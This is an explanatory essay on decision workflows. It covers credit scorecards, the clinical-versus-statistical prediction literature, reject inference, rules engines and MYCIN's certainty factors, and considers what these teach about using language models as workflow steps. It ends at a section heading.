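# Lessons from credit scorecards, rules engines and clinical decision support for using language models in workflows

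## Fixed rules and learned judgment in one decision process

A decision workflow is a fixed sequence of steps that takes a case to an outcome. A bank uses one to approve or refuse a loan application, and a card company uses one to allow or stop each payment. Most of the steps are rules, which are conditions that someone wrote in advance and that give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. But nobody can write out in advance the answers to some questions, such as whether an applicant will repay or whether a patient is about to get worse. For these, the workflow depends on learned judgment, an assessment drawn from data or training. For a long time, experienced employees made these judgments. Over the last seventy years or so, statistical formulas took over much of this work, and some organisations are now giving such steps to large language models, programs trained on very large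 amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language.

Over those seventy years, lenders, hospitals and card companies learned how to limit what a formula's score could decide, what to record when an employee overruled it, and how to notice when it was out of date. Each of these practices relies on particular properties of the older systems, so some may still work when the step is a language model and others may not. Those properties are easiest to see in a single case.

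### One loan application

Suppose a nurse asks a bank for $12,000 to buy a used car. (The bank's numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.) She fills in a form with her income, rent, debts and years in the job, and lets the bank fetch her credit record. Someone at the bank has already decided which facts to ask for.

Software then applies the eligibility rules. The applicant must be of legal age, live where the bank lends, and ask for an amount the product allows. Many banks keep such conditions in a rules engine, software that stores if-then rules separately from the program code. If she fails any of these rules, the application ends there, however good the rest of her file is.

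Next, a model calculates a score. A model here is a calculation, fitted to past cases, that turns the facts of a new case into an estimate, and the score is that estimate as a number. Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* describes the procedure. The lender uses its records of earlier borrowers to find the weights for income, debts and so on that best match who repaid and who did not. It then applies those weights to the new applicant and adds up the results. A scorecard expresses the weights as points for each answer. The best-known American score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850.

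The score is the first learned step in the nurse's application because a statistician derived its weights from old loans. The number of points for six years in one job, for example, came from that data rather than from a manager's decision. Once the bank has fixed the weights, adding up the points is as mechanical as the age check, and two applicants with identical answers get identical scores.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank sets a cutoff, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. Rona-Tas points out that the bank, not the model, chooses the cutoff. That makes it a written rule, and a commercial one, because a lower cutoff brings more customers and more bad debts. This bank approves at 680 and above and declines below 620. Scores in between form a referral band, where the case goes to a person. The nurse's score of 655 falls in this band.

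An underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risks, opens the nurse's file. The underwriter's judgment is also learned, from training and from seeing loans go wrong. The system has made no decision in the referral band, so hers is not an override, which is a human decision that departs from the system's. Refusing the nurse at a score of 700 would have been a high-side override, and approving her at 600 would have been a low-side one.

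Last, the bank sends a letter. If the bank has refused the loan, American law entitles the nurse to the main reasons, which the bank usually picks from a list of standard statements called reason codes. The letter follows a template, so this step, like the first, uses written rules.

An LLM component is a large language model that performs one bounded step of such a workflow. For example, if the nurse's file contained a typed paragraph explaining why she was out of work for four months, a model could extract a fact from it by sorting the explanation into one of five categories for the scorecard to use. A model could also take the underwriter's place, which would mean reading the whole file, weighing all the facts together and recommending approval or refusal. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether people should be trusted to weigh the facts.

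### Clinical and statistical prediction

The argument developed around *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula better forecasts what will happen to a person, given the same set of facts about them. The expert considers the facts and forms an impression, while the formula combines them in a fixed way. Meehl called the expert's method clinical and the formula's statistical. Later writers also call the statistical method "actuarial" or "mechanical".

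A fixed rule can combine facts even when those facts are subjective judgments. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study in which Wittman forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Her scale used fixed weights to combine 30 ratings by clinicians, some as interpretive as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Among the patients who went into remission, the scale had forecast the result correctly for 90 percent and the psychiatric staff for 52 percent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. People supplied every input to the scale, but the forecasts were more accurate when fixed weights combined the inputs than when people did.

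The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were for or against each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, and three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies. Meehl judged that the clinicians did better in one of them, but a later correction made it a tie, so the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them.

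Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* showed that careful statistical tuning had little to do with the formulas' success. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results. Dawes called a model "proper" if its weights were the best the data could yield, and "improper" if someone had chosen them another way, such as by making them all equal. He compared both kinds with human judges. The table gives correlations between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

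| What the judges forecast | Human judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
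| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Surprisingly, even formulas with random weights matched or beat the judges. Dawes and a colleague fixed only the direction of each variable, so that better test results always counted in a student's favour, and drew the sizes of the weights at random. The "model of the judges" is a formula fitted to the judges' own forecasts. It also beat the judges, probably because it applied their policy without their day-to-day inconsistency. The comparison in the bottom row needs some caution because the human figure, for an admissions committee, is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

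Dawes gave two reasons why crude weights do so well. First, weights fitted to few past cases are unstable, and a modeller needs some 15 or 20 cases per variable before fitted weights beat equal ones. Second, even large changes in weights often change the ranking very little. For example, if X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. Choosing the right variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction matter more, and Dawes thought people were good at that. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

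Dawes also gave an example from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to look at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and say which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. One of the ratios, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent correctly by itself, and only nine officers did better.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of the whole literature. Mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had already tallied the same 136 studies, counting only differences at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that measure, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were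 more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. The 8 exceptions had no subject or type of expert in common, so they did not indicate where human judgment might be the better choice.

That is strong evidence, but "formulas beat experts" overstates it. Nearly half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would award ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper, which is reasonable but doesn't show that it is more accurate. The evidence from lending is also thin. Rona-Tas counts only five studies on economic matters among the 136. The model did better in four, and by more than a marginal amount in two. A 1979 article conceded that nobody had reported a direct comparison between scoring and loan officers, yet later writers often cited it as proof that scoring was more accurate. Such comparisons are hard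 to run because lenders never see how the applicants they refused would have behaved.

Critics of the research suspected that the experimenters had picked poor experts. Dawes replied that the critics had had 25 years to produce better ones. A dean complained that a correlation of .4 was hardly an improvement on the committee's .2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest.

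Grove and Meehl also answered the common objection that sensible professionals use both methods. They argued that someone must still combine the facts in one way or the other at the moment of decision. A referral band partly avoids this choice by giving some cases to the formula and others to a person. The research offers little evidence on how well that division of labour works. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment on hard cases while the formula had to forecast them all, because these would have been unfair. Their tally therefore compares a person with a formula on the same cases and doesn't measure how well a bank does when it divides cases between the two.

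In his notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi contrasts this evidence with newer experiments in which people using quick rules of thumb judge well when problems are presented as they occur in ordinary life. He admits he has some difficulty reconciling the two literatures. Recht (2025) identifies three conditions under which Meehl's result should hold: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and decisions are evaluated only on average. Recht argues that statistical rules then come out ahead almost by definition. Consumer lending fits these conditions well, because a loan either defaults or doesn't, the application form records data in fixed fields, and the bank cares about the whole portfolio, although each applicant cares about a single loan.

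### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in its data. The person can reject the estimate without data on professors with broken legs, because he knows what a broken leg does to people and what going to the cinema involves.

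Lending has broken-leg cases too. The nurse might score 720 on the morning her hospital announces that it is closing, or 580 because the credit bureau has mixed her record with that of a woman of the same name. An underwriter who knows either fact should act on it, and a bank that forbade this would be making an easily avoidable mistake.

The example justifies an override only when the fact behind it is rare, anyone can check it, and it nearly settles the outcome by itself. An underwriter's feeling that the nurse sounded evasive on the telephone meets none of these conditions, although it may seem just as decisive to the underwriter. Rona-Tas reports that advocates of scoring argue that if a loan officer can state the reason for a decision, the modeller can in principle add that reason to the model. This works for a common reason such as evasiveness, which the bank can record and test against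 defaults, but it fails for a rare one, because a bank with three hospital closures in its records cannot estimate a weight for them.

People also notice a formula's failures more readily than their own. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. It is hard to tell from a single case whether an obvious error was a "broken leg", a decisive fact outside the formula that someone should have caught, or one of the ordinary misses that any method with a correlation of .46 will produce.

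A scorecard cannot take account of the hospital's closure, because the news arrives in an email and the form has no field for it. A language model can read the email, but it might give the closure too much or too little weight, or be swayed by an irrelevant remark about the applicant's tone of voice.

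## How a credit scorecard turns past loans into a decision

Scorecard builders can use only facts that lenders recorded, in the same form, about many earlier borrowers. The economist David Durand made one of the first attempts to find out which of those facts matter. His *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (1941), the first chapter of his book on instalment credit, describes about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders. Each lender supplied some loans that had gone well and some that had gone badly, and Durand compared what the two groups of borrowers had written on their applications.

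Some of the results surprised credit executives. According to Durand's *Summary of Findings*, women were better risks than men, and in most samples of cash loans a borrower's income had no relation to repayment. Durand combined the separate facts into credit-rating formulas, but he expected these to interest students of statistics more than lenders. The formulas left out character and past payment record, for which he had no data, and only a trained mathematician could follow how he derived them.

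It is unclear whether anyone in the business used his work. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, credits the spread of scoring mainly to Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded it in 1956, after leaving the Stanford Research Institute. They wrote to fifty large lenders to explain their idea, and the only reply came from American Investment, a finance company based in St. Louis. By 1958 it had the first two commercially produced scorecards, one for St. Louis and its surroundings and one for the state of Louisiana. (Poon's chapter places St. Louis in Louisiana. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, corrects this and identifies the first client as the Public Finance Company of Missouri, a subsidiary of American Investment.) By 1969 the company's 800 offices were using seven regional cards.

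Scorecards were designed for clerks in small-town offices, who had to work out the scores by hand. Fair Isaac found that clerks could add reliably at the counter but had trouble multiplying, and that they could manage about ten to twelve questions at most. The clerk looked up the points for each answer, wrote them down and added them up. On a sample card the firm printed in 1977, an applicant with both a checking and a savings account got 34 points, one with only a savings account got 20, and one with no bank account got 10. Two or more bad ratings at the credit bureau subtracted 40 points.

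Fair Isaac did the statistical work beforehand in San Rafael, California, and most of it was clerical. Its analysts, who had doctorates or nearly had them, drove to loan offices in strip malls and photographed handwritten ledger cards. Larry Rosenberger, who later ran the company, spent ten days doing this in 1974 and said he had gone to school for 19 years "to be able to take pictures of ledger cards". The firm then paid local women, from a roster of about two hundred, to turn the photographed records into number codes at home. This took judgment because each lender recorded late payments differently. One former executive estimated that 80 percent of the work was getting data into the model. A scorecard cost roughly $32,000 to develop.

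### Defining good and bad loans

The analysts needed two snapshots of each old loan, one from the day of the application and one from later, when the outcome was known. The first contained the facts a lender would have about a new applicant. The second showed whether the loan had turned out good or bad. Lenders disagreed about what counted as "bad", which could mean one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without paying anything. A loan that looked good after twelve months could also be bad after eighteen.

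The definition matters because the card predicts whatever its builder called bad. Durand's chapter *How Risks Can Be Studied* shows how differently two banks applied the same definition. He asked banks to count a loan as bad if it was more than 90 days late, if a co-signer had to pay, if the bank went to court, or if it wrote the loan off. In one bank's sample of bad loans, only 2 percent were very late with no further action by the bank. In another's, 90 percent were. The second banker said that he had few really bad loans, and that some of these borrowers had since received new ones. A card built on his sample would have predicted lateness, rather than the something closer to loss that the first bank's sample would have captured.

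Bad loans are also scarce. Durand imagined a lender with 237 bad loans and some 15,000 others, and advised keeping all 237 and drawing about as many good ones at random. Comparing two groups of equal size shows how good and bad borrowers differ, and requires copying far fewer records than a sample in true proportion. Because equal groups don't reflect how common bad loans are, the lender has to add that figure from its own books.

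### Weight of evidence

The next step is to measure how each answer relates to whether a loan turned out good or bad. Durand illustrated this with 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank, sorted by how long the borrower had worked in the same occupation. The last column of the table is a modern addition calculated from his percentages.

| Years in occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Weight of evidence |
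|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | −0.30 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | −0.45 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | −0.32 |
| 10 and over | 45.5% | 22.0% | +0.73 |

Durand divided the bad share by the good share and called the result the bad-loan relative. Today's builders turn the ratio over and take its natural logarithm, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out:

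weight of evidence = ln(share of good loans ÷ share of bad loans)

A weight of zero means the group is an average risk, a positive weight means it is better than average, and a negative weight means it is worse.

Suppose 30 percent of good borrowers and 50 percent of bad ones have some attribute, such as renting a furnished room. Its weight is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.50) = ln(0.6) = −0.51. If the lender has 3,000 good loans and 100 bad ones, the overall odds that a loan is good are 30 to 1. The renters have 900 good loans and 50 bad ones, so their odds are 18 to 1, which is 0.6 times the overall odds. Each attribute multiplies the odds in this way. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a clerk only had to add the weights.

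The differences between the first three rows of Durand's table mean little in a sample of 200 loans. He warned that samples this small show only whether a group is better than average, worse, or about the same. A scorecard builder would therefore merge the three rows into one group, everyone with less than ten years in the occupation, which has a weight of −0.36.

Classical scorecards are still common, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) describes how builders make these choices now. By convention, each group should hold at least 5 percent of the cases and contain both good and bad loans. The weights should also rise or fall steadily from one group to the next, so that the card makes sense to the people who use it.

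Poretschkin and Naeven built two example scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, about 7 percent of whom had fallen more than 90 days behind. When they first split monthly income into equal-sized groups, the share who fell that far behind dropped steadily as income rose, except at the bottom, where it was 8.8 percent in the poorest group and 9.1 percent in the next. Borrowers who had left income blank did better than average, at 5.5 percent, so they were put in a separate group. A finished scorecard in the same paper uses rounder income boundaries. Its points rise steadily from −4 for incomes up to 3,000 a month to +5 for 10,000 or more, and a blank gets +2.

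### From weights to points

Adding up the raw weights would count some things twice. People who have just started a job have often just moved house too, so a short time in the job and a short time at the address are partly the same piece of bad news. Logistic regression corrects for this overlap. It looks for the constant and the coefficients that best fit the known outcomes in the equation

ln(odds) = constant + b₁ × weight₁ + b₂ × weight₂ + …

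with one coefficient, b, for each question on the card. If an answer adds nothing to what the other answers already reveal, its coefficient comes out near zero. If it overlaps with them in part, the coefficient usually falls somewhere between zero and one.

The last step is to convert this into convenient whole numbers, and here the builder makes two arbitrary choices. Suppose 600 points is to stand for odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 additional points are to double the odds. The documentation for Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives the arithmetic. The factor is 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9, so

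score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

Toad's own example puts 600 points at odds of 50 to 1, which lowers the offset to 487.1. A score of 600 therefore has no meaning without its scale, and the numbers in this example are unrelated to the 620 and 680 that the nurse's bank used.

An attribute's points are its weight times its coefficient times the factor, plus an equal share of the constant and the offset so that the points add up to the score. With a coefficient of 0.8, the furnished room lowers an applicant's score by 0.8 × 0.51 × 28.85, or about 12 points. Because each answer has its own points, a lender can see which answers lowered the score most, and the reason codes in refusal letters depend on this.

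Poretschkin and Naeven's card also shows that some characteristics can carry many more points than others. Every 20 points doubles the odds. The best and worst income groups are 9 points apart, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. Borrowers who have never been 30 to 59 days late are 37 points apart from those who have been late twice or more, which changes the odds by a factor of 3.6.

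They built two cards. An algorithm chose the groups and questions for one, and they chose both by hand for the other. They then tested each card on borrowers it had not been built on. Given a good borrower and a bad one picked at random, the automated card ranked the good one higher 85.2 percent of the time, and the handmade card 85.0 percent. This fits Dawes's findings. A lender here could use the handmade card, which its staff can explain, with almost no loss of accuracy in ranking borrowers.

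### Setting the cutoff

A 2007 blog post by Scientific Marketer, *The Deceptive Simplicity of Scorecards*, retells a story from Mary Hopper, who worked at Fair Isaac for many years. She showed a bank's board that one borrower in twenty would default in segment A and about one in eight in segment B, and recommended lending only to A. The chairman suggested that the bank lend only to the 19 in 20 borrowers in A who would repay.

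The score gives the odds of repayment for a group of similar people, and the lender must then decide which groups to lend to. Durand saw that the lender needs to know which of the riskier borrowers would lose it money at the rates it charges. That depends on the lender's costs as much as on its borrowers.

Suppose a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $2,000. The lender needs 20 good loans to cover one bad one, so it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1. On the scale above, those odds give a score of 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 20, or about 588.

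| Score | Good loans per bad loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 | −$147 |
| 580 | 15 | −$31 |
| 588 | 20 | about $0 |
| 600 | 30 | +$32 |
| 620 | 60 | +$66 |
| 640 | 120 | +$83 |

Take an applicant who would score 595 without the furnished room. At that score, the lender expects to make about $20 on the loan. The room brings the score down to 583, and the lender now expects to lose about $19, so it declines. (With these figures, even Hopper's segment A would lose a little as a whole, since 19 good loans earn $1,900 and the bad one costs $2,000.)

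The profit column levels off at high scores and falls steeply at low ones. A lender that sets its cutoff 20 points too high turns away loans worth up to about $49 each, while one that sets it 20 points too low accepts loans that lose as much as $91 each. When business conditions change, the lender can move the cutoff without rebuilding the card. If the loss on a bad loan rises to $4,000, the break-even odds double and the cutoff rises by exactly 20 points, to 608. Head office can make that change for every branch at once.

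All of this relies on calibration, which is how closely the odds a score stands for match what happens to the loans. A card can rank applicants perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If loans to applicants who score 588 turn out to have odds of 10 to 1, the lender loses an average of $91 on each.

### The loans nobody made

The sample of old loans has no outcomes for the applicants whom the lender refused. Many of the people scored with the new card will resemble those applicants.

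Durand recognized that his formulas came from loans that had already passed a lender's inspection, so they were useful only for weeding out more applicants after that inspection. Selection could also hide a factor's importance. He thought it might partly explain why income seemed unrelated to repayment, since lenders had already turned away paupers and the unemployed, leaving him no loans that showed the effect of a seriously inadequate income. He warned that such a result was no reason to pay less attention to the factor. A lender that stopped checking income because of his data would have approved the kinds of applicants the data left out.

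A lender can lack repayment data for a large share of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the published records of Lending Club, an American online lender, for 2012, when the company made 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Nearly half of all applications (180,903) had a credit score below 660, and none of these led to a loan. The records therefore contain no repayment data for applicants with such scores, so any estimate of how they would have repaid is extrapolated from people with better scores.

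Reject inference methods try to fill in the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. The simplest builds a scorecard from the approved loans, uses it to label each rejected applicant good or bad, and then builds a new scorecard from all applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) develops a more careful version that outperformed earlier methods on a real set of loans. But the labels come from the first scorecard, so if it is wrong about the rejected applicants, the second is trained on its mistakes.

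*AI-BAAM* (2025) built a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia from approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium and none low, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine risk. That may well be right, but nobody lent to these businesses, so the result shows only that the scorecard's ratings were consistent with the original rejections.

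The evidence that reject inference works is mixed. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumptions behind reject inference hold only under narrow conditions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports simulations in which the researchers knew how the rejected applicants would have behaved. Their method recovered a bit more than a fifth of the accuracy lost by training only on approved applicants.

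In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) explains why the lender's own records may be unable to settle the matter. He returned to a German bank's data that he and two colleagues had analysed in 2013. The bank had received 9,780 applications and approved 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The 2013 analysis used a statistical correction that requires a shadow variable, which is a fact about each applicant that helps to predict repayment but is related to approval only through repayment. Bücker and his colleagues had chosen the number of months at the current address because it had the least influence on approval. He later found that it had almost no connection with repayment either.

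None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked, and Bücker proves that this was no coincidence. A lender that builds its scorecard to predict default will give points to any fact that helps, which disqualifies the fact because it then affects who gets approved. Most of the facts that the scorecard leaves out don't predict default. The exceptions are facts that matter in a way the card can't represent, for example if the risk is high at both extremes and the card allows only a straight line. But to recognise such a fact, the analyst would already have to know a good deal about how the missing loans would have turned out.

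Without a usable shadow variable, the data barely limit estimates of how much approval favoured good applicants. The 2013 model had estimated that a good applicant's odds of approval were 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's recalculated range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and he does not vouch for its accuracy. He also tested nine effects that had looked statistically solid among approved loans to the bank's existing customers. When he allowed for good applicants having been up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as bad ones with the same recorded characteristics, only the effect of the worst credit-bureau class still clearly pointed in the same direction.

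The more dependable remedy is to make some of the missing loans. Durand suggested "experimental loans", a temporary lowering of standards to see what happens. The lender learns most from these loans if it picks the applicants at random. If an underwriter chooses the rejected applicants who seem most promising, the lender will learn little about the rest. If the lender approves every twentieth applicant from a range of scores below the cutoff, it can count each of them as twenty applicants when it builds the next scorecard.

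This costs money, though the lender can estimate how much in advance. In the example above, applicants 20 points below the cutoff have odds of 10 to 1, and each loan to them loses about $91 on average. Durand thought a study needed at least 200 bad loans. To collect that many at these odds, the lender would have to make 2,200 loans and lose about $200,000. A large bank can afford that, but a small one may not. The cost rises quickly further down the scale, so lenders will learn most about applicants they nearly approved and very little about those they would never consider. The experiment also leaves about 200 borrowers with a debt they can't repay.

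### One population and one product

Fair Isaac built separate scorecards for St. Louis and Louisiana because it considered their borrowers different populations. Its analysts held that "the model for x could not be used for y", and for years the firm built each client's scorecard from scratch using that client's own files. This was good for business, but it also had a sound statistical basis.

The simplest is that the overall odds differ from place to place. Suppose a lender takes the example card, built where there were 30 good loans for every bad one, to a region where there are 15. Even if good and bad borrowers give the same answers as before, every score now corresponds to half the odds, and the cutoff of 588 lets in loans at odds of 10 to 1. If the lender noticed the change, it could correct for it by raising the cutoff by 20 points. The same thing can happen in one place as the applicants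 change over the years, and lenders later adopted the population stability index to watch for that.

Moving the cutoff does not help when the same answer predicts risk differently in a new group of borrowers. Among car buyers in Durand's samples, long repayment contracts were much more common in new-car loans that ended in repossession than in those that were paid off. Contract length had no special significance in used-car loans, so a card built on new-car loans would have penalised used-car buyers for long contracts without good reason. Owners of real estate were the better risks in both New York and Los Angeles, although they made up 16 percent of borrowers in one sample of good loans from New York and 40 percent in a similar sample from Los Angeles. A card built on other loans may therefore still rank people fairly well, but its odds, and any cutoff based on them, will probably be wrong.

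Poon points out that in the 1960s the same applicant could have different odds at two lenders on the same day, because each lender compared her with its own past customers. That began to change in the 1980s, when Fair Isaac started to build general-purpose cards from credit-bureau files, which cover the customers of many lenders. It still could not make one card for the whole country, because the bureaus recorded different facts in different ways and each needed its own card.

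## How rules engines and expert-system shells work

A lender needs hundreds of old loans with known outcomes to build a scorecard. Many decisions have no such records, but someone can still explain how to make them. In the 1970s, researchers began writing these explanations as production rules, which are if-then statements that software can apply to a case.

*Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes the basic design of a production system, which has an unordered collection of rules and a working memory that holds the facts about the current case. The engine finds every rule whose conditions match the facts, selects one, and carries out its actions, usually adding, changing or removing a fact. It repeats these steps until no rule matches.

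### Three rules and one application

Suppose the nurse's bank has these rules:

- Job rule: if the applicant has been in her job for less than six months, her employment is unstable.
- Co-signer rule: if her employment is unstable and the loan is over $10,000, the loan needs a co-signer.
- Referral rule: if the loan needs a co-signer and the application names none, it goes to an underwriter.

The nurse started her job five months ago, wants $12,000 and has named no co-signer. At first only the job rule matches, so the engine adds the fact that her employment is unstable. That makes the co-signer rule match, and its action makes the referral rule match. After three cycles her application is with an underwriter and the engine stops. (Engines normally avoid applying a rule twice to the same facts. Otherwise the job rule would keep firing forever.)

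The bank could list these three rules in any order and get the same result, but with some sets of rules the order matters. Suppose the bank adds a shortage rule that removes any note of unstable employment if the applicant is a nurse. Once the job rule has fired, the shortage rule and the co-signer rule both match. If the engine selects the shortage rule, the note is removed and the nurse needs no co-signer. If it selects the co-signer rule, she needs one, and removing the note afterwards doesn't change that. Engines therefore need a policy for choosing between matching rules, such as selecting the one with the higher priority number.

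The engine in this example worked forward from the facts, a method called forward chaining. Lecture slides from the University of Hamburg compare it with backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it. Any condition not yet known to be true becomes a new goal. To find out whether the nurse's application should go to an underwriter, a backward-chaining engine would start with the referral rule and work back through the co-signer rule to the job rule. No rule determines how long she has been in her job, so the software would prompt someone for the answer. If the loan amount were already recorded as $8,000, the engine could drop the co-signer rule at once and skip the question.

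Forward chaining suits cases where all the facts are already available, as on an application form. Backward chaining is better for a consultation, where someone has to look up and type each answer.

### What the Rete algorithm saves

Matching can be very slow. Forgy reports that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on it. A simple engine compares every condition with every fact in every cycle. With 1,000 conditions and 300 facts, it makes 300,000 comparisons per cycle, even if the last action changed only one fact.

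Forgy's Rete algorithm stores the results of earlier comparisons. It first turns the rules' conditions into a network of small tests, and rules that have a condition in common can share its test. In the nurse's case, the network records at the start that the loan is over $10,000, which is half of what the co-signer rule needs. When the fact about unstable employment is added, the engine passes only that fact through the network and combines it with the stored result, without checking the size of the loan again. If an action removes a fact, the engine deletes the partial matches that depended on it.

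In the best case, the time per cycle doesn't depend on the number of facts and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of rules and steeply with the number of facts. Forgy recommended the method only where the facts change slowly, because an engine that replaces most of its facts in every cycle gains little from storing them.

### Certainty factors

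The nurse's bank can state its rules without qualification because they are its own policy, but doctors can rarely be that definite about a diagnosis. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It used backward chaining and eventually had about 500 rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the team's history of the project, reports that the doctors who supplied the rules used words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 showing how strongly the conditions supported or opposed the conclusion.

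If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

combined certainty = a + b(1 − a)

For factors of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule covers 60 percent of the distance to complete certainty and the second covers half of what is left, but the result is the same in either order. When a rule's conditions are uncertain too, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor. It ignores conclusions with a certainty of 0.2 or lower, so it doesn't ask questions about every remote possibility.

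The formula treats each rule as independent evidence. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so two rules based on them may partly count the same thing twice. In a scorecard, logistic regression uses past cases to correct for such overlap. MYCIN had no such correction, so its rule writers had to notice the overlap themselves.

In an invented example of how far the formula can go wrong, 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection. Each of two signs appears in 90 of the infected patients and 90 of the other 900. Taken on its own, each sign therefore raises a patient's chance of infection from 10 percent to 50 percent. The team originally defined a certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, which here is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.44. The formula combines two such factors into 0.69, which corresponds to a 72 percent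 chance of infection.

If the two signs always appear together, the second adds nothing and the chance of infection is still 50 percent. If they occur independently within each group, 81 infected patients and 9 uninfected ones have both, so the chance is 90 percent. The formula gives 72 percent in both cases. That answer would follow from probability theory if the signs were independent both among uninfected patients and among all patients, which is impossible with these numbers. It could still be right by coincidence, for example if 81 infected and 31 uninfected patients had both signs.

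Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a formal analysis of such assumptions in 1976, and the MYCIN team agreed with much of it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same history, concedes that the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "was flawed". The factors also mixed probability with importance. For example, rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A certainty of 0.8 therefore did not mean the conclusion would be right eight times out of ten.

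MYCIN's treatment advice depended very little on the exact values of its certainty factors. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With only 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the treatment changed in only one. Even with 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. One drug often works against several organisms, so MYCIN could rank them wrongly and still recommend the right drug. Rough numbers were good enough, as with Dawes's crude weights. The formula for combining factors would be riskier in a task that needed the single most likely diagnosis, or where many weak rules applied at once, because twenty rules with factors of only 0.2 combine to 0.99.

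The team also removed MYCIN's medical knowledge and kept the rest, including the backward chaining, the certainty factors and the software that showed users which rules lay behind a question or conclusion. The result was EMYCIN, an expert-system shell to which other people could add their own rules. They used it for lung function tests, electronics and tax advice, among other things. EMYCIN suited problems in which the user has a fixed set of facts and must choose from a known list of answers. It worked poorly for planning, and even MYCIN needed specialised procedures outside the ordinary rules to choose a drug combination.

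### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

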